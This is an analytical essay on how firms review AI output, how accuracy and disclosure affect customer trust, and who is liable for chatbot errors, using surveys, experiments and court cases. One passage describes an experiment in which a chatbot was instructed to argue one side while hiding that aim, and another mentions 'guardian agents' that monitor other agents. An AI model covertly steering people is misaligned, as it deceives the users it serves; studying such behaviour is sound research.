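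Surveys of how much people trust and check AI seem to contradict one another. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey commissioned by the software company SAS. Lagonsin's *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (2026) covers one by Workiva, which sells software for company reporting. HR Dive reports a survey of workers by the company Connext Global. Resume Now, which helps people write CVs, published its own survey. Most published accounts paraphrase the survey questions, so the third column gives the gist of each question.

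| Sponsor | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Do AI agents play some role in your organisation's decisions? | Nearly 90% yes |
| SAS | The same | Do you trust agentic AI? | 66% yes |
| Workiva | Executives, from a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals | How confident are you in the accuracy of AI output without human review? | 84% at least somewhat |
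| Workiva | The same | Have internal audits caught AI mistakes before they reached the board or the public? | 26% yes |
| Connext | 1,000 American adults who use AI in their daily work | What makes workplace AI reliable? | 17% said it is reliable without oversight, 35% with light review, 35% with dedicated oversight |
| Resume Now | 1,012 employed American adults | How often do you review AI output before using it? | 40% every time, 25% most of the time, 17% only when something seems off, 18% usually trust it as it is |

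The largest apparent conflict is between the 84% of executives who are confident in unreviewed output and the 17% of workers who call AI reliable without oversight. Both groups could be right about the same AI. If it is correct 95% of the time, an executive can reasonably be "somewhat confident" in it, while a worker who finds a mistake in one of every twenty documents would still supervise it. Workers also have to correct the mistakes, and nearly half of those in Connext's survey said this takes about as long as doing the task by hand, while 11% said it takes longer.

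Small changes in survey wording can have large effects. In SAS's *Study* of the year before, only 33% of respondents reported "complete trust" in agents. The newer figure of 66% does not show that trust doubled, because many people who trust a tool would not say they trust it completely.

"Some role" in decisions can also mean many things. In a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, paid for by SAS and Microsoft, 99% said their banks use AI in decision-making, Noto (2026) reports in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*. Only 10% said that AI already makes credit or risk decisions by itself at scale, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), though 76% expect it to do so within five years. The 10% figure is more useful to a lender deciding how far to go, because it shows that few banks have removed people from such decisions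 so far.

Workiva's 26% is the share of executives who said an audit had caught mistakes in their company's AI output, not the rate at which AI makes mistakes. Executives at a company that never audits its AI's output can truthfully answer no. If only 40% of the companies carried out audits, the 26% would be about two-thirds of those that did. The mistakes also never reached the board or the public, which is how an audit should work.

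The Resume Now survey is the weakest of the four. Its headline figure, that 35% of workers "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output, combines those who usually trust the output with those who check when something seems off. It is also unclear who answered the question about reviewing. Only 40% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work, yet 52% said AI plays some part in their working week. The answers about reviewing add up to 100%, so they come either from about 400 users or partly from people who had no AI output to review.

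Dayanand, in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, reports that 72% of 800 senior executives said they would approve critical decisions by AI agents even if they could not review the reasons. Harris Poll ran the survey for the software company Dataiku. An executive who has to sign for a £2 million decision may behave differently, because answering a questionnaire has no consequences.

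People also interpret "override" broadly. 菲律宾商报's *Organizations with trustworthy AI practices are 15 times more likely to see* (2026), a reposted SAS press release, reports that 97.2% of users override AI recommendations in at least some cases. Someone who has done it once in a thousand cases is counted the same as someone who does it every day. According to Semafor's article, the most common reason for overriding an AI was that it had not explained itself well enough, which respondents gave more than twice as often as the output being wrong. A more accurate AI might therefore not reduce overriding much. Better explanations might, but the experiments described earlier suggest that people would then also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

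### AI that checks AI

Because of the cost of review, some firms give the job to another AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that business leaders in Britain are doing this even though they know AI makes mistakes. In the research, by GWI, 81% of leaders said AI was an everyday tool. 56% had relied on AI for a major decision and later found that its information was false or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses as a result.

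The 56% is a share of leaders, so it is weak evidence of how often the AI was wrong. A leader who relies on AI for 100 major decisions has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad insight, even if each insight has only a 1% chance of being wrong. Leaders who rely on human advisers must sometimes get bad advice too, and the figure includes no comparison with them.

Firms that build AI agents seem to be adding automatic checks while keeping human ones. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) compares two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat, from July and August 2026. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for evaluating AI rose from 31% to 59%. Among firms using agents, the share that let agents change live software based on automatic tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%.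 The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

One month is a short time for such a large change. Each survey used a separate group of volunteers from VentureBeat's audience, and the August group, of 140, included more people with the final say over buying AI. This difference does not seem to explain the change, because the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. But the volunteers' firms may still differ from other firms, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

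These firms have some reason to be careful about automatic tests. Of the respondents whose firms test AI features before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one feature had passed and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure counts firms rather than features, and a firm that releases hundreds of features is likely to have at least one such failure.

Deloitte mentions a further step, "guardian agents", which monitor and test other agents and can block their actions. A guardian agent can read everything in full, however repetitive, but it may miss the same errors as the AI it monitors. It is therefore better suited to replacing a reviewer who skims than one who knows the borrower.

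### What people actually do

Records of how people review AI output are scarcer than surveys. The most detailed come from software, where programmers comment publicly on proposed changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied more than 2,000 open-source projects by AI developers and other organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026.

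Regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But by June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per 1,000 lines had fallen to 46% of its 2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with signs of it.

The share of code changes that were reviewed hardly moved between the two years, but the attention reviewers gave each line seems to have halved. If surveyed in both years, these programmers would have given the same answer about whether they review one another's code. The same could happen at a lender whose officers still sign off every summary but open the accounts half as often. The lender would have to check its software's logs to notice.

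With 2.8 times as much code and 0.46 times as many comments per line, the programmers would have written about 30% more comments in total, so they had not necessarily become lazier. This estimate is rough because the two figures do not cover exactly the same changes, but it suggests that the amount of code grew faster than the time people had for it.

Reviews were rarer for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of these accounts' changes. That share later fell below 30% across all projects, and to about 40% in the projects that were active throughout.

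Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because reviewers would also write fewer if the code were better or if an AI reviewer had already dealt with the simple points. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive. The projects they studied are open-source AI software, where habits may differ from those in a bank.

### Whether better accuracy leads firms to review less

Executives give reasons beyond model accuracy for limiting AI's authority to make decisions, so more accurate models won't necessarily lead firms to review less. In the survey of banks, 79% named distrust of their data as a reason, and 77% named regulation or compliance. In Workiva's survey, only 11% of executives thought their data was good enough for AI, and a better model would not fix data problems such as a lender's out-of-date customer records.

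Banks' statements also mention other concerns. Noto reports that JPMorgan Chase uses AI models it built itself to detect fraud, write software and identify risks, but restricts outside agents' access to its systems for security reasons. UBS told investors in October 2026 that it had given its employees more than 12,700 personal AI agents. That figure shows how fast a bank can distribute AI, but doesn't measure how closely anyone checks the results.

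Competition, however, pushes firms to review less. Noto also cites a survey of 1,000 dealmakers by Datasite, which sells software for corporate deals. Of those surveyed, 71% expected firms that ignore AI to struggle to compete over the next five years. This pressure may lead a firm to cut review before its AI is accurate enough, but without it a firm may keep reviewing long after it needs to.

Causal evidence on this question is thin. Surveys record the reasons people give, and most comparisons over time cannot separate the effect of better models from those of cheaper models, rivals' decisions and growing workloads. In the open-source data, comments per line fell by more than half even where there was no sign of AI use. This suggests that volume explains the drop at least as well as trust in AI's accuracy does, though some of that code probably came from undetected AI.

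SAS's claim that firms with "trustworthy AI practices" were 15 times more likely to report a strong return on AI has a similar weakness, because well-run firms may have both better controls and better returns. A lender with several branches could produce stronger evidence by giving half of them a more accurate version of its LLM, keeping cost and workload the same, and seeing whether the officers in those branches review less.

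### Four firms

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now uses AI for most of its programming. In an October 2026 securities filing, it said that the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need more than 45 hours a day to read it all with the same care. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

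Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct the work and review it at a higher level. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, describes a stage of adoption in which automatic reviews do the routine checking and people step in only for exceptions, and he says Anthropic is at that stage. The change has greatly increased output, but its effect on engineers' understanding of their work is less clear. One employee described days when everything breaks, adding, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, and a rise in output does not show whether more faults are getting past review.

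Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let an AI assistant answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company reported that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

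Klarna kept the assistant, a fact left out of many accounts that treat the case as a failure of automation. In November 2025, the company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna ended up with something close to the lender's rules for its chatbot, where AI answers routine questions and a person is available for the rest. Siemiatkowski's explanation also suggests that cost, more than accuracy, determined how far the company went at first.

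In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, offered the staff their jobs back and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed them. The dispute was about workload, so it could have continued even if the bot had answered every question correctly.

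Upstart, an American company whose AI assesses applicants for personal loans, is the closest of the four to the lender. It automated about 70% of its loans from start to finish when it listed its shares in 2020, and 92% in the second quarter of 2025, when it reported its first quarterly profit since early 2022. People handle the remaining cases, so this is selective automation on a large scale. Upstart uses statistical models trained on past repayments instead of an LLM that writes summaries, and it can learn from hundreds of thousands of small, similar loans, far more data than a lender gets from 1,000 varied business applications a month. Upstart's profit shows that a lender can automate about nine loans in ten and still make money. It is weak evidence that removing people helped, because Upstart had also automated most of its loans during the three years when it was losing money, a period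 of higher interest rates.

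## How accuracy and human review affect customers' trust

When Klarna began recruiting people again, it wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, even though its AI assistant still did the work of hundreds of agents. A firm may keep people involved solely to give customers that option, because customers who distrust an answer may ignore it or leave, however accurate it is. Trust can mean what customers say in a survey or what they do, such as buying, coming back or asking for a person. The two can differ, and neither necessarily matches how often the AI is right. Customers can waste time double-checking everything a 99% accurate chatbot tells them, or act on wrong answers because they believe everything a 70% accurate one says.

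### What customers notice

Suppose a customer asks the lender's chatbot four questions a year. If 5% of its answers are wrong, she has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the lender cuts the error rate to 1%, the chance falls to 4%. In both cases she will probably get four correct answers, so she can hardly tell from her own experience that the chatbot has improved. She may also not notice a wrong answer. She will discover a mistake about opening hours when she finds the door locked, but an early-repayment fee that is £200 too high can look reasonable.

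Customers notice speed and tone straight away, and in an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, these seem to have affected their ratings more than whether the AI solved their problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 customer service workers who supervised an AI that handled some of their standard chats with 345 who handled every chat themselves. On the standard chats, the supervised AI reduced the average length by 16.8% and customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem did not change significantly.

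Supervisors could take over a chat at any time, and an algorithm called them in when the AI couldn't handle the chat or the customer seemed frustrated. The table compares each kind of AI chat with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
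| A person took over because the question was too hard for the AI | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| A supervisor chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| A person took over because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |

Customers served by the AI alone finished far sooner than those served by humans and came back no more often, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication. The comparison is probably biased in the AI's favor, because the AI-only chats went smoothly enough to need no human help, while the matching human chats include some that an AI would have struggled with. The AI may therefore have left more problems unsolved than the figures suggest. Customers rated only 17% of all chats in the experiment. The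 experiment took place in August 2024, so a current AI might do better.

When supervisors took over chats with frustrated customers, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suspect that the supervisors saw these chats as lost causes, and recommend stepping in earlier. The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not randomise when a person stepped in, and some of these customers would have become just as angry with a person.

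The AI left workers more time for their other chats, which made up about 94% of the total. They gave these customers more attention and received ratings 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly.

### What people say and what they buy

Surveys generally find little trust in AI. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 32% of Americans said they trust AI. But a person who distrusts AI in general may still believe a chatbot about a branch's opening hours, so a lender can predict little about its own customers' behavior from answers to such a general question.

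Customers also say they want to know when they are dealing with AI. Aissist, which sells AI for customer service, cites a 2026 survey by the communications company Twilio in which 76% of consumers wanted AI to identify itself. In the same survey, 81% of brands said their AI does so immediately, but only 22% of consumers agreed. Some brands may be exaggerating, or customers may be overlooking the notice. If customers are overlooking it, experiments in which everyone sees the notice will overstate its effect in practice.

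Sales records show that many people will use an AI when they have no alternative. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied an online retailer that had no staff to answer questions from people who had not yet bought anything. In late 2023, the retailer randomly assigned 44,614 of these people to either an AI chatbot or an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. Product returns and ratings were no worse, so customers did not seem to regret what they bought.

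The experiment compared having an AI with having nobody, so it does not show that customers would choose an AI over a person. Fang and colleagues also could not tell how much of the increase came from useful information and how much from persuasive writing. Sales can therefore rise even if customers' trust does not match the chatbot's accuracy any better.

### How trust responds to errors

People tend to forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, with their pay depending on the forecasts. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after the same mistake.

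In other experiments, by contrast, people follow advice more readily if they think it comes from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes both findings and suggests they can be reconciled because people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, so they trust them at first and then lose trust quickly when one errs. Customers might therefore trust the lender's chatbot more than a new member of staff at first, but lose that trust sooner.

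*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) cites experiments in which people took more advice from decision aids when the aids' stated and observed accuracy was higher. Giving customers some control over the output may also increase their trust, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. For example, a lender could let a customer correct the figures behind a repayment estimate.

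The kind of mistakes an AI makes can matter as much as the number. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied Dewey, a chatbot for parents that picks the closest match from a store of prepared answers. People had checked every answer, but Dewey sometimes misinterpreted a question and gave the answer to a different one. When asked which car seat to buy, it once explained where in the car to install a seat, and another time discussed the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless to someone choosing a car seat, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

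In the experiment, 905 parents or parents-to-be each read five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. In the last two, one group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and the other saw absurd ones. Other parents had rated both kinds of mistake equally useless. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more in the group that saw absurd mistakes. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other. Within three weeks, 1.3% of this group and 3.3% of the other had used it, which is only about 6 and 15 people.

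Dreyfuss and Raux think people judge an AI as they would judge a person. Suppose a customer believes that 90% of advisers are good and err 2% of the time, while the other 10% are bad and err 20% of the time. She also believes that 5% of a good adviser's mistakes are absurd, compared with half of a bad adviser's. If she sees an adviser make a reasonable mistake, the chance that the adviser is bad rises from 10% to 37%. If the mistake is absurd, it rises to 92%. This reasoning is sound for people, but an AI that is usually right can still make absurd mistakes. Most of Dewey's answers, for example, were very useful.

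A lower error rate may therefore fail to raise trust. Suppose the lender's chatbot used to misunderstand 100 questions in every 1,000, always in ways a person might. A new version misunderstands only 60, but in absurd ways. If each absurd mistake does 1.8 times as much damage to trust, as the experiment suggests, the total damage rises by 8% (60 × 1.8 = 108). Errors would have to fall by 44% for the damage to stay the same. This calculation is rough because the parents saw two mistakes in a row. A firm whose AI makes fewer mistakes of both kinds will still lose less trust than before.

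Absurd mistakes are safer in one respect, because customers notice them. Someone choosing a car seat would not rely on advice about baby food. A plausible but wrong repayment fee does not reduce customers' trust in the lender until someone discovers the error, and by then a customer may have acted on it. If the lender used complaints to decide which errors to fix first, it would fix the embarrassing ones before the harmful ones.

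People can also trust an AI too much for the same reason. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people repeatedly chose whether a human or ChatGPT should attempt a maths problem. ChatGPT was better at the hard problems (66% right, against 23% for humans) and worse at the easy ones (66% against 78%). When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people and the AI was old, but the result is a reason to hesitate before giving a chatbot a human persona.

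### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, customers bought much less when a chatbot said it was one. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a person. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by 79.7%, which implies that the chatbot then sold about four-fifths as much as an inexperienced worker.

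Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The chatbot was the same whether or not they knew, so knowing what it was affected their judgment more than how well it performed. The effect was weaker among people with experience of AI, and when the chatbot identified itself later in the call. Late disclosure is a poor remedy, though, because it works by withholding the information while customers are deciding.

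A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested a voice chatbot that offered loads to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that it was a chatbot reduced the response rate by about 11%. Drivers were more responsive when the chatbot used filler words and interjections, and disclosure then had less effect. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and a driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than someone receiving a sales call, so the smaller effect may not mean that people have become more accepting of AI.

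Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the people who use it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged someone who did or did not disclose using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it fell by 20%. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who thought AI was accurate. If the public hears that AI has become more accurate, the loss of trust may therefore shrink but not disappear.

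Keeping quiet is risky too. Trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use of AI.

Later work supports the basic finding. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found it again in a new experiment and a replication. People who disclosed AI use seemed to depart from normal practice and to be less committed to their work and less authentic. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested 547 people's reactions to a written message and found a penalty whether AI wrote the whole message or only helped to write it.

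Much of this evidence comes from people who read about a situation and had nothing at stake. It also mostly concerns work where personal effort is part of what the client pays for. A customer asking about a fee probably doesn't care whether a person put effort into the answer, but one who writes to say she can't repay her loan may care a great deal if nobody at the lender wrote the reply. The University of Arizona, where Schilke and Reimann work, notes that the trust penalty might fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable, but nobody yet knows whether it will.

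Customers are sometimes right to trust a chatbot less. In July 2026, shortly before an EU duty to disclose chatbots took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested different notices on people in Britain. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which was instructed to argue for one side of an issue and hide that it was doing so. The chatbot was less persuasive to the group that saw those instructions beforehand. If the lender's chatbot is instructed to steer customers towards longer loans, a notice that only identifies it as AI omits the fact that matters most to them.

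### "Reviewed by a person"

Telling customers that an employee has checked the AI's work may not prevent the penalty. Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann tried this in their experiments, and also when they said that AI had only done the proofreading. Mentioning AI may lower trust before the reassurance can help. These tests compared reviewed AI output with output where nobody mentioned AI, so they don't show whether telling customers about the review helps when they already know that AI is involved.

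Whether such a label should raise trust depends on how thorough the review is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 letters that a lender's AI drafts contain an error. An officer who reads carefully and catches 80% of the errors leaves 10, while one who skims and catches 10% leaves 45. Either officer's letters can truthfully be labeled "reviewed by a person", so a customer can't tell which kind of review hers received. If she thinks the two are equally common, she should expect about 28 errors per 1,000 letters, which is nearly three times the careful officer's rate and well below the skimmer's.

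A superficial review can be worse than none. Suppose that without the label, customers check letters themselves and catch 30% of the errors, so 35 of the 50 do harm. If the label leads customers to stop checking, and the officer only skims the letters and catches 5 errors, 45 do harm. The danger grows as the AI improves, because reviewers tend to read less, for the reasons given earlier, while the label stays the same.

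A more informative label would report how many errors the lender found. For example, the lender could say that it checked 400 randomly chosen answers last month and found 4 wrong. Customers could compare that figure with another lender's, and a lender with a poor record could not honestly make the same claim. Such a label would also draw attention to the errors, which may be why few marketing departments would choose it.

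In one experiment with news articles, listing the sources behind an AI-written story largely removed the loss of trust caused by labelling it as AI-written. But a list of sources can reassure readers who never open them, and wrong answers often cite sources too. A link to the exact line in a lender's fee schedule deserves more trust because the customer can check it in a few seconds.

When a company promises easy access to a person, customers can test that promise themselves. The Alibaba results suggest that this access works best when customers reach someone before they lose patience, and when that person has the time and authority to solve the problem. A button for reaching a person may do little for trust if it leads to a long queue.

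### AI behind a human agent

AI can also help employees who talk to customers themselves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose firm gradually gave them an AI that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

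Customers also treated the agents better. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average tone of customers' messages had been 0.14, and the AI raised it by 0.18. Before the AI, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats, and that share fell by almost a quarter. The agents' tone barely changed, because they were already extremely polite.

These measures of behaviour are more convincing than a survey, but they do not isolate the effect of accuracy. The firm designed the AI to suggest empathetic replies, and the AI also made agents more fluent and quicker to solve problems. Any of these could have put customers in a better mood. The firm did not assign the AI at random, so other changes may also have contributed.

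*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba in which some agents were given an AI that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which they could use, change or ignore. The Tuck School of Business, where one of the researchers works, reports that service became faster and customers more satisfied. AI therefore raised satisfaction when it advised agents, whereas in the other Alibaba experiment it replaced them and ratings fell. The two experiments covered different kinds of chat, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is consistent with customers reacting to the conversation as well as the answer.

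Neither arrangement helps much if the firm cannot fix the underlying problem. Harvard describes another experiment with AI-assisted agents, in which customers who complained again about the same problem got faster replies but were hardly any happier. Their complaints came from faults such as repeated delivery failures, which better-written replies did not fix.

### Selling human review or selling speed

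A lender could advertise that a person reads every application and answers every call. Customers may value this even when it adds no accuracy, because a person can listen, make an exception and be persuaded. The Alibaba ratings support this, since customers scored the AI lower even when they had no greater need to come back. But the disclosure experiments suggest that letting customers talk to staff is a stronger selling point than having staff check the AI's work.

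The cost of offering human answers depends on how many customers want them. Suppose a human answer costs the lender £4 more than a chatbot's, and losing a customer costs it £500. Having people answer all 20,000 questions a month would cost an extra £80,000, so the lender would have to keep 160 customers a month who would otherwise leave to break even. If only the 5% of customers who ask for a person get one, the extra cost is £4,000 a month, and the lender breaks even by keeping 8.

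An opposing argument is that customers mainly want a correct answer quickly. Invoca's *AI in Customer Experience* (2026) describes a survey of 700 Americans who had recently made an important purchase, such as insurance or a car. CX Foundation (2026) reports that 75% of respondents hang up after too long on hold, 25 points more than the year before, and argues that speed can matter more than whether a person or an AI responds. Invoca sells software to the companies that would act on this advice, and the wording "too long" almost guarantees a high figure. The increase is more informative than the figure itself, if Invoca asked the same question in both years.

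A slow human service can leave more people without a correct answer than a fast but less accurate chatbot. Suppose 1,000 customers call a lender, its staff are right 99% of the time, and 10% of callers hang up before anyone answers. Then 891 get a correct answer and 9 get a wrong one. If a chatbot instead answers everyone immediately and is right 97% of the time, 970 get a correct answer and 30 get a wrong one.

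The chatbot gives 79 more correct answers and 21 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 3.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is probably true for questions about opening hours. For questions about early-repayment fees, the lender should probably let callers wait, because a caller who hangs up can try again tomorrow, but one who gets the wrong figure may act on it and repay a loan.

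## Responsibility for errors and legal duties to keep a person involved

If a customer repays a loan early because the lender's chatbot misquoted the fee, the lender will usually have to make up the difference, whether or not an employee saw the answer first. But other arguments for keeping a person involved would apply even if the AI never made a mistake, and some of them have become law.

### Who pays for an error

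In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction but did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

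Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another. A lender that quotes a wrong fee may therefore have to pay even if it links to its fee schedule beside the quote.

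The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A firm can meet that standard without being right every time or having a person read every answer. How much testing would have been enough is unclear, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared firm might win a similar case. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, but this one applied ordinary negligence law. The lender would be wise to keep its audit results and a record of how quickly it fixed the errors they revealed.

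Liability may still give a firm too little reason to check its AI's outputs. A customer can claim only if she relied on the error, lost money and later discovered the mistake. If a lender's chatbot misquotes the early-repayment fee to 60 customers in a year and each loses £200, the total harm is £12,000. If only five of them notice and complain, the lender pays £1,000, a twelfth of the harm. The gap is probably widest for plausible errors, which customers are least likely to notice.

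A firm that sells professional work can lose part of its fee over errors. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report reviewing an automated system for penalising jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had found that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The government department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. They may well have been right, but readers could not have used the invented sources to check them.

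Courts often penalise the person who signed the document. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, though only one of them had used ChatGPT. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an AI-drafted brief without checking it properly.

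Such penalties have not stopped the problem. More than half of the court matters in the public tracker described earlier date from 2026. It is still reasonable to hold lawyers responsible for the filings they sign, because they can look up a citation in a minute or two, and if they don't, the court and the other side have to. It is harder to justify holding a credit officer responsible when she must sign fifty summaries a day and each takes much longer to check.

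Insurance can spread the cost, but insurers have started to treat AI errors as a separate risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A misquoted fee would normally fall under professional liability cover instead, so the lender needs to read both policies. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London back a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers losses when an AI performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot tested at 97% accuracy and kept making mistakes at a rate of 3%, the policy would not pay out and the lender would bear the cost of those errors itself.

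### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Many people feel that somebody must answer for a decision that does harm, and an LLM cannot pay damages or lose a job. *Moffatt* suggests that a lender can be responsible even if none of its employees made the decision, because Air Canada was liable for an answer that no employee gave. A firm can also put a named manager in charge of the whole system. If she chooses the LLM, sets its limits and reads the audits, she can prevent more errors than an officer who signs one summary at a time. The need for somebody to be responsible therefore supports giving a person authority over the system more than it supports reviewing every output.

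Besides compensation, a rejected applicant may want to know why the lender refused and to have someone reconsider. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they have no idea why a firm made it. A common reply is that firms can give reasons and hear appeals after an automated decision, so a person needs to review only the disputed cases.

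Suppose the lender refuses 300 applications in a month and 15 of the refusals are wrong. Checking each refusal for twelve minutes would take 60 hours. If officers instead reviewed only appeals, and 40 applicants appealed, including 9 of the 15 wrongly refused, officers could spend 90 minutes on each appeal in the same time. The applicants could also supply facts that were not in the file, such as a new contract.

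But six of the wrongly refused applicants never appeal, perhaps because they assume the lender was right. And no one will appeal against a loan the lender should not have granted. An appeal is also of little use to a company that needs the money to pay wages on Friday. Appeals are therefore a reasonable substitute for prior review only if applicants know why they were refused, can appeal easily and get an answer before the harm is done.

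Another argument for keeping a person involved is that some decisions require choosing between competing interests. Suppose a lender earns £5,000 on a loan that succeeds and loses £45,000 on one that fails. If it counts only its own money, it should lend whenever the chance of failure is below 10%. If it also counts £5,000 of benefit to the borrower's staff and town from each successful loan, the limit rises to about 18%. Making the AI more factually accurate cannot settle which limit is right, so the choice should belong to people who have to defend it, such as the lender's directors.

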